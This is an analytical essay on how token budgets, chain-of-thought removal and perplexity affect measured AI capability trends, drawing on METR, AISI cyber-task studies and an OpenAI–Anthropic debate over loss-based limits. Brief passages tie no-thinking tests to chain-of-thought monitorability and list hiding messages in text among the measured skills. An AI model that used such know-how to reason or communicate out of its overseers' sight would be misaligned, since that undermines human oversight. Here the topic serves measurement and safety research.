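Selecting successful runs could also hide a trend if models increasingly succeeded only on unusually cheap tasks. This is possible because the time a task takes a human only weakly predicts how many tokens an agent will use on it. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared expert difficulty ratings with agents' token use on 500 software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench and found a rank correlation of 0.32. Of the problems rated at less than 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. Accuracy rose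 modestly from the cheapest runs to slightly more expensive ones and then levelled off, and some of the most expensive failures came from agents repeatedly viewing and editing the same files.

A test with spending caps largely avoids these problems. The reanalysis multiplied the probability that a run succeeds by the probability that a successful run costs less than a given share of human pay. It then found the task length at which this product, the chance of succeeding within the cap, is 50%. Since 2024 this affordable horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the cap was 1/4 of human cost, 1/32 of human cost, or there was no cap. METR's own doubling time for the period is about the same, at 89 days.

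The caps lowered the horizons, and the strictest ones removed some models from the trend. But strict caps did not slow the trend, as they should have if rising relative costs had driven it. Although Ord's data show steep costs near a model's limit, the capped trend is better evidence on whether such costs explain the growth in horizons, and it supports Greenblatt's view.

### Falling prices at a fixed score

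The cost of a given level of performance also falls quickly after a model first reaches it. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison, described earlier, the cost of a fixed score fell threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year if that rate continued. At that rate, the $350 an hour that Ord calculated for o3 would have dropped to his human rate of $120 in about eight months, so there would be only a short delay between what he calls possible and affordable performance.

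His claim about the frontier is consistent with falling prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2026), quoted in METR's review, found that a fixed level of capability becomes much cheaper over time while "achieving frontier performance continues to demand higher frontier expenditure". These trends can both hold because developers and users spend the savings on harder tasks. Forecasters need the price trend at fixed capability to estimate when today's best performance will be cheap, and the trend in frontier spending to estimate what next year's best performance will cost.

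### Which budget a fit should hold constant

On a benchmark with fixed tasks, the human cost of each task never changes, so holding spending per task constant also holds its ratio to human cost constant. This is not true in a fit of time horizons, because the tasks get longer as models improve. A budget of $4 is 3.3% of the human cost of a one-hour task but only 0.33% for a ten-hour task. With a fixed budget, newer models would have to spend less and less for each hour of human work the task represents.

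The size of the difference depends on how strongly the horizon responds to spending. Let e be the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1% larger budget, which is 1 at Ord's sweet spot and 0.1 at his saturation point. Treating e as constant gives

log h = a + e log x

where a rises as models improve. At the horizon, the budget is x = ρwh. Substituting this and solving for log h gives

log h = (a + e log(ρw)) / (1 − e)

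If spending per task is fixed, log h grows as fast as a. If the cost ratio is fixed instead, log h grows 1/(1 − e) times as fast as a, because the budget rises with task length.

Greenblatt guesses that, for some tasks with answers that are easy to check, using eight times as much inference doubles the horizon, which makes e one third. The GPT-5 figures in Ord's analysis give a similar value, about 0.31, although they come from the truncated curves. If e is one third, a horizon that doubles every 3 months at a constant cost ratio doubles every 4.5 months at constant spending per task. At the saturation point, where e is 0.1, the doubling time at constant spending per task is only 3.3 months.

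The same correction applies to fits on training compute. In the fit mentioned in the first section, ten times the training compute went with about five times the task length. If the cost ratio stayed roughly constant across those models, as the reanalysis suggests, and e is one third, then ten times the training compute would bring only about three times the task length at constant spending per task.

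For time horizons, the cost ratio is the better quantity to hold constant. The budget can then grow with the work, as a human budget would, and it is still apparent when a developer reaches a longer horizon by spending a larger share of what a person would cost. When prices per token differ between models, as they did in the FrontierMath comparison, tokens per task are a worse choice even for a fixed benchmark.

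## The UK AI Security Institute's tests at several token budgets

METR chooses a token budget it expects to be large enough and reports one time horizon per model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has instead tracked how scores change as the same models use more tokens. It has also fitted trends in time horizons on cybersecurity tasks at two token budgets, and the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

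### How the 2026 study worked

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three successive Claude Opus models and three successive GPT-5 models on five benchmarks. They also included AISI's existing data from two cybersecurity tests, for a total of 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

| Benchmark | Content | Tasks | Token cap per run |
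|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 12 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 100 | 5 million |
| HealthBench | Difficult medical conversations | 100 | 10 million |
| AISI's cyber exercises | Short, self-contained security problems | 71 | 50 million |
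| The Last Ones | One simulated network attack in 32 steps | 1 | 100 million |

The caps count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. An agent rereads its history at every step, so rereading can use up much of a large cap. When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model. At that length, a 10-million-token cap covers only about 77 steps.

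On the five main benchmarks, each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback and five without. It could submit up to 999 answers per run, and after each one it was prompted to refine the answer or try something different. In the runs with feedback, the model was told whether each answer was correct, or on HealthBench how many points it had earned, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. In the other runs, it received only an acknowledgement. To prevent endless loops, a second model ended a run when it judged three or more answers in a row to be equivalent. The cyber data came from five runs per task, all with feedback.

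To turn these runs into a capability curve, McFadyen and colleagues recorded when each run first reached its best score. Let s_i be the best score of run i, which on most of the benchmarks is 1 if any submission was correct and 0 otherwise. Let κ_i be the number of tokens the run had used when it reached that score. The curve for the run is

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

and the model's cumulative curve is the average of S_i(t) over all its runs. One set of long runs therefore gives a score for every smaller budget. As with METR's curves, this probably understates what agents told of a smaller budget would score. The curve also cannot fall. A model that finds the right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one keeps the credit.

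The study measures growth at the cap as

g_cap = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

where y is the height of the cumulative curve. This converts the gain from the last doubling into points per tenfold increase, so it is the g of the first section, measured at the end of the curve. McFadyen and colleagues call the remaining growth weak if g_cap is below 1 point. By that test, all six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the cyber exercises were still improving at the cap, while all six on HealthBench had flattened by 16,000 tokens.

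A curve can pass the test with very little growth. A g_cap of 1 corresponds to a gain of only 0.3 points in the last doubling, and two late successes among a model's 355 runs on the cyber exercises are enough to exceed it. On FrontierMath, where each model has 60 runs per feedback condition, a single late success gives a g_cap of 5.5.

### How much the usual budgets miss

Testers often leave their budgets out of published results. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources and found no token limit in 42 of them. For benchmarks that limit time or the number of turns instead of tokens, they estimated how many tokens their own runs had used on reaching that limit. The table gives the average gain across models from the usual budget to the tested cap. The last column divides that gain by the number of orders of magnitude between the two budgets.

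| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

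The study concludes that token budgets above the usual level improve software engineering scores little. For TerminalBench, that conclusion depends on the baseline. The gain is small mainly because the cap is only 1.4 times the usual budget. Per tenfold increase in budget, scores rise almost as much as on FrontierMath. The baseline of 7.3 million tokens is also generous, since it corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, while the median task allows 15 minutes. The shortest limit, ten minutes, corresponds to about 930,000 tokens.

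AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post about the same research, starts from 1 million tokens and reports larger gains. Raising the budget to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks and about 22% on mathematics and academic questions, although the budget for Humanity's Last Exam was capped at 5 million. These are almost certainly relative increases, because the study's average gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam were only about 12 points. On FrontierMath, for example, a gain of 11.7 points to 62.5% is a relative increase of 23%.

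The baseline for Humanity's Last Exam is slightly too low. The published limit of 64,000 tokens covers only a model's output, while the study's curve also counts its input. A run therefore reaches 64,000 tokens on the curve before it has produced that much output, which makes the later gain look larger.

The models also varied widely around the averages, with a spread of 11 points on FrontierMath and 10 on Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving.

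AISI had seen the same pattern in cybersecurity a few months earlier. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points. About 8% of the tasks were solvable only with a budget between 10 and 50 million tokens. A run with the 50-million-token cap cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

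### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that older models could not, solves the same tasks more consistently, or needs fewer tokens and so finishes more tasks within the cap. McFadyen and colleagues measure these separately. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on those tasks, and efficiency is the number of output tokens that a successful run takes.

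They then estimated how each measure changes with a model's release date, adjusting for task difficulty. The table shows the difference their coefficients imply between the oldest and newest model on a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | No clear change |
| Cyber exercises | +49 | +22 | 75% fewer |
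| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | 33% fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | No clear change | 49% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | 19% fewer |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five, and efficiency on four. On the cyber exercises, the newest model needed 25% as many output tokens as the oldest, and 40% as many on the 27 that every model could solve.

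Efficiency matters less for scores at a large cap because a model gets no extra credit for solving a task with tokens to spare. If newer models differed from older ones only in efficiency, a larger budget would narrow the gap between generations until the older models caught up. Gains in reach widen the gap at larger budgets when the newly solvable tasks take many tokens, because a small cap hides those gains. On the cyber exercises, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, newer models' curves also rose more steeply with each tenfold increase in tokens, so the value of g in those tests depends on the model's generation.

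One explanation for the steeper curves is that newer models can keep improving at budgets they almost never met in training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, calls this compute extrapolation. Models without this ability, which Tillman believes included o1 and DeepSeek-R1, stop improving at about the largest budget they used per task during training. The theory fits AISI's results, but outsiders cannot test it directly because developers do not publish how much compute their models used on each training task.

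### The growth trend at two budgets

AISI measures time horizons at an 80% success rate instead of METR's usual 50%. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon on its cyber exercises had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The estimate allows models 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI kept this cap low to compare models over time, and acknowledged that it understates what they can do.

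AISI later estimated horizons at 50 million tokens as well. For models released over the past year, the frontier trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million than at 2.5 million. The 4.7-month figure covers a longer period, so dividing it by 1.6 would not give a valid doubling time at the larger budget. As a hypothetical example of a 60% difference, if horizons doubled every 4 months at the small budget, they would double every 2.5 months at the large one. Over a year, that would be 8-fold growth compared with 28-fold.

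The level of the horizon changed even more. The larger budget raised it from roughly 2 hours to 14 at the frontier, and from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for another recent model. A separate group, Lyptus Research, also found a longer horizon with a larger budget. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that the group's estimate of the 50% horizon for GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget went from 2 to 10 million tokens.

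The slope of the trend increased with the budget because newer models had a larger e, which in the last section stood for how strongly a model's horizon h responds to a larger budget. If e were the same for every model, going from 2.5 to 50 million tokens would raise each log h by e log 20 and leave the slope unchanged. At the frontier, the horizon rose sevenfold with 20 times the tokens, which implies an e of about 0.65.

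This is a measured example of the problem that the first section illustrated with invented numbers. If the newer models had more training compute, fits of log h to training compute would also have different slopes at the two budgets. A forecast of cyber horizons therefore needs to state the token budget for its growth rate as well as for its starting level.

The steeper trend does not depend on spending close to the cost of human labour. At the $120 an hour on METR's chart, 14 hours of work costs $1,680, and the most expensive run in AISI's March data cost less than 4% of that. Newer models may cost more to run, but the margin is wide. For both trends, AISI also kept tokens per task constant as the tasks got longer, so by the argument in the last section, both understate how fast horizons would grow if spending stayed at a constant share of human cost.

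### Why a cap affects long tasks first

AISI's explanation is that tasks which take people longer also take agents more tokens. AISI compared human time with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each task, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 cyber exercises. The relationship was roughly a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b, with b between 0.7 and 1.0

At b = 1, a task ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens, and at b = 0.7 it needs five times as many. A fixed cap therefore doesn't affect short tasks but stops the agent before it can finish long ones. The Last Ones would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

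AISI illustrates the power law by saying that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. These round figures rise faster than the fitted exponent implies. Even at b = 1, the hour-long task would need only 60 times as many tokens as the one-minute task, rather than roughly 1,000 times as many. The exponent and the token counts for tasks of similar length are a better basis for planning a test.

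If tokens were the only obstacle, raising the cap 20-fold would make the longest solvable task 20 times as long at b = 1 and 72 times as long at b = 0.7. The frontier horizon rose only sevenfold, so the models must also have failed long tasks for reasons that more tokens could not fix.

The exponent may also be too low, because the analysis includes only tasks that some agent solved, and agents are least likely to solve long tasks that need unusually many tokens. The relationship is looser for individual tasks, as the weak link between difficulty ratings and token use on SWE-bench showed. It is easier to see here because the tasks range from minutes to many hours.

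Some support comes from mathematics. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares models to strong human solvers on a public collection of mathematical programming problems. The hypothesis was that the number of tokens needed for a correct answer would grow faster than human time, but most of the fitted exponents were below 1. The fit covers only problems that a model already solved with moderate reliability, so the same selection effect could affect it.

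Some of the newest models had little trouble with the longest tasks. The suite AISI described in May 2026 had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt with 2.5 million tokens. Any rise in that model's horizon at 50 million tokens must therefore come from shorter tasks.

The longest task in that suite took 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer ones. In May, AISI had said that without the 2.5-million-token cap, models succeeded too often for it to calculate horizons. The later estimates use a penalised fit, which gives a finite answer even when a model solves almost everything, but that answer depends partly on the penalty. The 60% figure is also uncertain because it depends on the horizons of the best models at the larger budget. The direction of the effect is better established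 than its size, because newer models also gained more from extra tokens on FrontierMath and TerminalBench.

### Feedback that users may not have

Some of the measured gains depend on telling the model when it is wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it. Repeated submissions explain much of the difference. From the first submission to the last, the success rate rose by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. Feedback also made a statistically significant difference on SWE-Bench Pro, but not on the other three main benchmarks.

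A programmer can often get feedback on whether an attempt worked by running tests, and success is obvious in many security tasks. Someone with a hard question about history or medicine usually can't get such feedback. The cyber trend comes entirely from runs with feedback, so it applies to people who can check whether an attempt worked.

Even for runs without feedback, the scoring is more generous than ordinary use, because a run counts as a success if any of its submissions is correct, while a user would have to know which one to trust. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Success rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick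 the best submission recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

### When more tokens do not help

A curve may be flat because the models stopped before using their full budget, rather than because the extra tokens didn't help. In the runs without feedback, the rule against repeated answers ended 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam and 94% on FrontierMath, and the rest reached the cap. A higher cap could hardly have changed these results, but a different prompt or scaffold might have. On TerminalBench, by contrast, 34% of runs reached the cap.

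Agents also stop early without being told to. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents a budget of 5 million tokens and asked them to turn their abilities into efficient tools that could process a large workload. In 39 of 60 runs, the agent declared the task complete on its own. One submitted only 49 answers with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. Letting the other runs exceed the budget improved some substantially, but the agents still fell short of what the task required.

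Dividing a large budget among several attempts can also raise the success rate. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run allowed the full budget with ten runs that split it, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, it raised the rate by only 3 points on average and lowered it for the three newest models, because a tenth of the budget was too little for some problems.

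The largest gain from dividing the budget was on HealthBench, from 50% to 78%, but noisy grading may have inflated it. A language model grades the answers on a scale from roughly 0 to 1, and the differences between its scores and those of two stronger graders had a standard deviation of 0.24. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in both directions cancel out in an average, but this does not hold when one success in ten is enough. With that much noise, an answer that deserves 0.20 would pass the study's threshold of 0.38 about 23% of the time, and at least one of ten such answers would pass 92% of the time if the errors were independent. The errors cluster on certain questions, so the true inflation is smaller.

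On other tasks too, starting again may become a better use of tokens than continuing as runs get longer. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) ran four agent systems on four benchmarks with up to 100 million tokens and rated their solutions on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The best of ten independent samples has those odds against another single sample, so independent sampling gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. The agents kept improving throughout, but beyond a certain budget they gained points no faster than independent sampling would.

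AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. On difficult tasks, this figure fell as the token budget grew, then rose again because the extra tokens went to runs in which the model had already made a fatal mistake or could not solve the problem. The budget with the lowest cost per success can therefore be smaller than the one with the highest success rate.

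AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. A steeper average trend can obscure these declines.

### How far the results generalise

The finding that budgets change growth rates comes from one type of cyber task and a few frontier models. The wider study covers more fields but uses a single simple scaffold, which could partly explain its weak gains on HealthBench. FrontierMath contributes only 12 problems, all public, and some may be in the newer models' training data.

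Smaller tests only partly predict results at large budgets. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) found that each task tends to become solvable within a fairly narrow range of token counts, and that the smooth overall curve comes from adding up many such tasks. With this approach, 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart, while the full evaluation took five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. But short runs and older models poorly predicted which new tasks a new model would solve, and those tasks account for much of the difference between AISI's two trends.

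AISI's tests have also grown since the study, and some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026). *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), also from AISI, reports that both models solved AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The study's newest model dates from April 2026, so its estimates of the gains from larger budgets may be out of date for current frontier models.

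## Measuring capability with the thinking removed

AISI found different growth rates at two token budgets, and neither budget is more correct than the other. A budget with no visible thinking is less arbitrary. If a model must answer with a single token, T is 1 and log T is 0, so the inference term drops out of C = k log F + g log T + b. The fitted slope on training compute is then k, even if g rises with training compute. At any larger fixed budget, a rising g would distort the slope. This result is exact only if scores stay log-linear down to one token, and they may not. But it is why a test without thinking appeals to people who want to isolate the effect of training.

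### Time horizons without a chain of thought

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks without chain of thought (no-CoT). The benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, knowledge, tool use and safety-relevant skills such as hiding messages in text. The researchers wrote a prompt for each benchmark and constrained the output format so that the model could not write reasoning tokens before its answer.

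The researchers measured the difficulty of each question in two ways. One was the time a person needs with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some benchmarks came with such times and the researchers ran small trials for others, but for the rest they relied on estimates by Claude Opus 4.7. The other was the number of reasoning tokens o3-mini used in its shortest successful attempt out of eight. They then estimated each model's 50% horizon by fitting an S-curve, as METR does.

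| Measure of difficulty | GPT-5.5's 50% horizon | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | about 3 minutes | 373 days | 167 to 691 days |
| o3-mini's reasoning tokens | about 1,500 tokens | 437 days | 341 to 571 days |

The second interval is narrower partly because it leaves out uncertainty in the token counts, while the first allows for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed little when Ward and colleagues dropped any single model, used only questions with measured human times, or added tasks with long answers and many steps. Within single subjects, the doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days.

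The token horizon measures how much thinking later training has made unnecessary. Without thinking, GPT-5.5 can answer about half of the questions on which o3-mini needs 1,500 tokens. At a doubling time of 437 days, the horizon takes about four years to grow tenfold. Models have sometimes shortened their thinking much faster. The ninefold reduction in tokens from o4-mini to GPT-5.2 on FrontierMath took eight months.

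### What the gap between the trends can tell

Ordinary time horizons, measured with thinking allowed, have grown much faster. Ward and colleagues compare their result with an older METR estimate, and growth is even faster in METR's current figures.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | No-thinking growth as a share of this trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without chain of thought | 373 days | 2.0 times | – |
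| METR, older estimate | 182 days | 4.0 times | 49% |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 35% |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 24% |

The last column compares growth rates on a logarithmic scale. The remainder, between half and three quarters of the growth, might come from thinking. Ward and colleagues attribute most capability gains since GPT-4 to reasoning that models write out. The timing is also consistent with this explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that METR's trend accelerated by 40% in October 2024, a month after o1-preview came out.

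The percentages are much too uncertain to serve as measurements. Even if METR's 131 days is exact, the share could be from 19% to 78% given the interval for the no-thinking trend. The figures also cover different periods. The 373 days describe growth since 2019, most of it before reasoning models existed, while METR's two faster figures describe only recent years, so the 182-day estimate is probably the fairest comparison of the three.

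The tasks also differ. METR's are software jobs that an agent carries out over many steps, while the no-thinking trend rests mainly on questions with short answers. A doubling from 3 to 6 minutes on the no-thinking set may not be as hard as a doubling from 3 to 6 hours on METR's. Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks in METR's own set.

Ward and colleagues warn that forcing reasoning models to give short answers may lower their scores, because the models weren't trained to work that way, and they describe their results as a lower bound. Since only the newer models have reasoning training, these lower scores would also slow the fitted trend and exaggerate the contribution of thinking. Other errors raise the scores. Some questions test factual recall, which requires no reasoning, and a model that writes a long answer can do some of its reasoning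 within the answer.

A better comparison would give the same tasks to the same models with thinking on and off. Epoch AI's older index data come close to this for the Claude Sonnet models. Between February and September 2025, the versions without thinking improved 58% as fast as the versions with it. But 58% is not the share of progress due to training, because better training also helped the newer model gain more from thinking.

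### Perplexity

A measure from before the era of chatbots removes deliberation more completely. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The tester shows the model a passage and records the probability p_i that it gave to each token before seeing it. The average loss over n tokens is

L = −(1/n) Σ log p_i

and perplexity is e^L. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Training lowers the same quantity on the training text, which is the loss in the first section's L = A F^(−α) and in other older scaling laws.

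When perplexity is measured, the model must assign probabilities at each token without writing out any reasoning first. OpenAI therefore says that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Testers also normally measure the base model, after pre-training but before reinforcement learning, when it has no effort settings.

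Perplexity and the tests without thinking seem to measure much the same ability. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models built on base models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought. draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*.

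### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

Perplexity became a policy question in November 2026. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards, and published OpenAI's own figures. It proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea of limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that they suggested Pachocki's perplexity as the measure.

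OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Models that solve such problems almost certainly think at length, so the 0.76 marker reflects a large inference budget as well as a level of loss.

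Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training. As the basis for a limit, it has the drawback that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. Kaplan's examples pair the loss of several models with their values on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. The Japanese news site oaoage lists them in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026):

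| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on capability. Kaplan's point concerns reinforcement learning, but o1 and o3 also generate far more tokens than GPT-4o, and the figures do not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the extra tokens. Some capability differences that loss does not reflect have little to do with the inference budget. Claude 3.6 Sonnet (an informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) scored 3 points higher than its predecessor, although neither model thinks at length.

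The earlier estimates of what reasoning training added depend on whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 kept their predecessors' base models. Nearly equal losses make it more plausible that they did, though different base models can have the same loss.

According to oaoage, Kaplan raises two further objections. Developers can shift the number by changing how they set up training or format the test. A cap would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites Anthropic's post for the further point that developers could use the time under a cap to find better training methods. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability and how much AI speeds up AI research.

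### How far the loss figures can be trusted

Each developer tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not the levels. Even within one company, loss per token depends on how text is split into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 225. The loss per token is 0.90 for a model that splits the passage into 250 tokens and 1.00 for one that splits it into 225 longer tokens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

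A developer who wanted a poor perplexity figure could also get one easily. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that does occur, yet it could be as capable as any other model.

The shape of OpenAI's curve is surprising and has raised doubts. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected lines to the losses OpenAI published, leaving out its unreleased internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. It fell more from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 than it would in three years at the slower rate, so it fell very little between GPT-4 and the end of 2025. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, which was a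 larger model, OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

Ord suspects a measurement artefact because recent models train on more code and OpenAI tests on code. Ivanov's results make a large effect less likely. Ivanov tested open-weight models on web text, code and miscellaneous material, all written after the models' training data ended, and found that perplexities on the three correlated strongly. But these were not OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's held-out dataset is small.

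If the acceleration is real, the yearly doubling of no-thinking horizons reported by Ward and colleagues may already be out of date. GPT-5.5, the newest model in their study, has about the same loss as GPT-4.5. Much of the fall in loss came later, with the GPT-6 models, and models with lower loss tend to give better answers without thinking. The extrapolation to horizons of 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030 assumes that the old rate continues.

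### Progress at a fixed perplexity

Ivanov also put a number on the complaint that loss misses later training. The data were 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and the regression was

ECI = a + βL + γt

where L is the base model's loss, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and t is the release date. The coefficient γ is the yearly gain for models with equally good base models. It came to 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so progress at fixed perplexity ran at 52% of that rate. Ivanov infers that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to closed models.

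The 6.9 rate comes from all 19 models, while the 13.3 rate comes only from record-setting models. The regression also has no term for the inference budget. If newer models write longer chains of thought, γ includes the effect, as would a trend in capability at fixed training compute. Longer chains are unlikely to explain all of the 6.9-point annual gain. A tenfold larger budget added a little under 3 index points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and at that rate budgets would have to grow more than 200-fold a year to produce 6.9 points. Much of the gain more likely comes from better post-training.

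### What these measures are good for

Loss is the better of the two measures for studying training compute. An analyst who fits loss to training compute can estimate algorithmic progress in pre-training without mistaking longer answers for better algorithms. The analyst still needs the right value of F, which developers seldom publish. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. McCandlish added that people tend to overestimate the figure (凤凰网, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

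Removing visible thinking also doesn't hold the computation per token constant. A larger model does more arithmetic per token, and a looped model passes each token through the same layers several times. draganover cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is looped. If so, some of the recent fall in OpenAI's loss could come from extra inference compute that doesn't show up in token counts. Analysts would also need to know the FLOP per token.

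Tests without thinking take little compute, and they are useful for studying monitoring because they indicate how much a model could work out without writing it down. They are much less informative about the systems people use for hard work. GPT-5.5 has a time horizon of 3 minutes without thinking, while Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, reached more than 5 hours on METR's tasks when it could think and use tools. A forecaster who starts from the no-thinking trend therefore also has to predict how much thinking will add to each new model, and that amount has been growing.

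## Forecasting models that derive capability from training compute

Long-range AI forecasters often start by projecting how much compute developers will buy, because that is easier to project than capability. They then convert compute into capability using a relationship fitted to past data, so any bias from growing inference budgets carries over into the forecast. Inference budgets also matter once AI systems do useful work, because the more compute each task uses, the fewer tasks a given stock of chips can complete.

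### Time horizon as a function of compute and algorithms

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to METR's trend if compute grew more slowly. Their model starts from

Y = F(AC)

Here Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute (in earlier equations it was capability), and A is a multiplier for better algorithms. The product AC is effective compute, which lets analysts compare models from different years. F can be any smooth function.

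Algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute of their own:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

E is experiment compute, λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. Algorithmic progress slows when A^β grows faster than E^λ and speeds up when A^β grows more slowly, so the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

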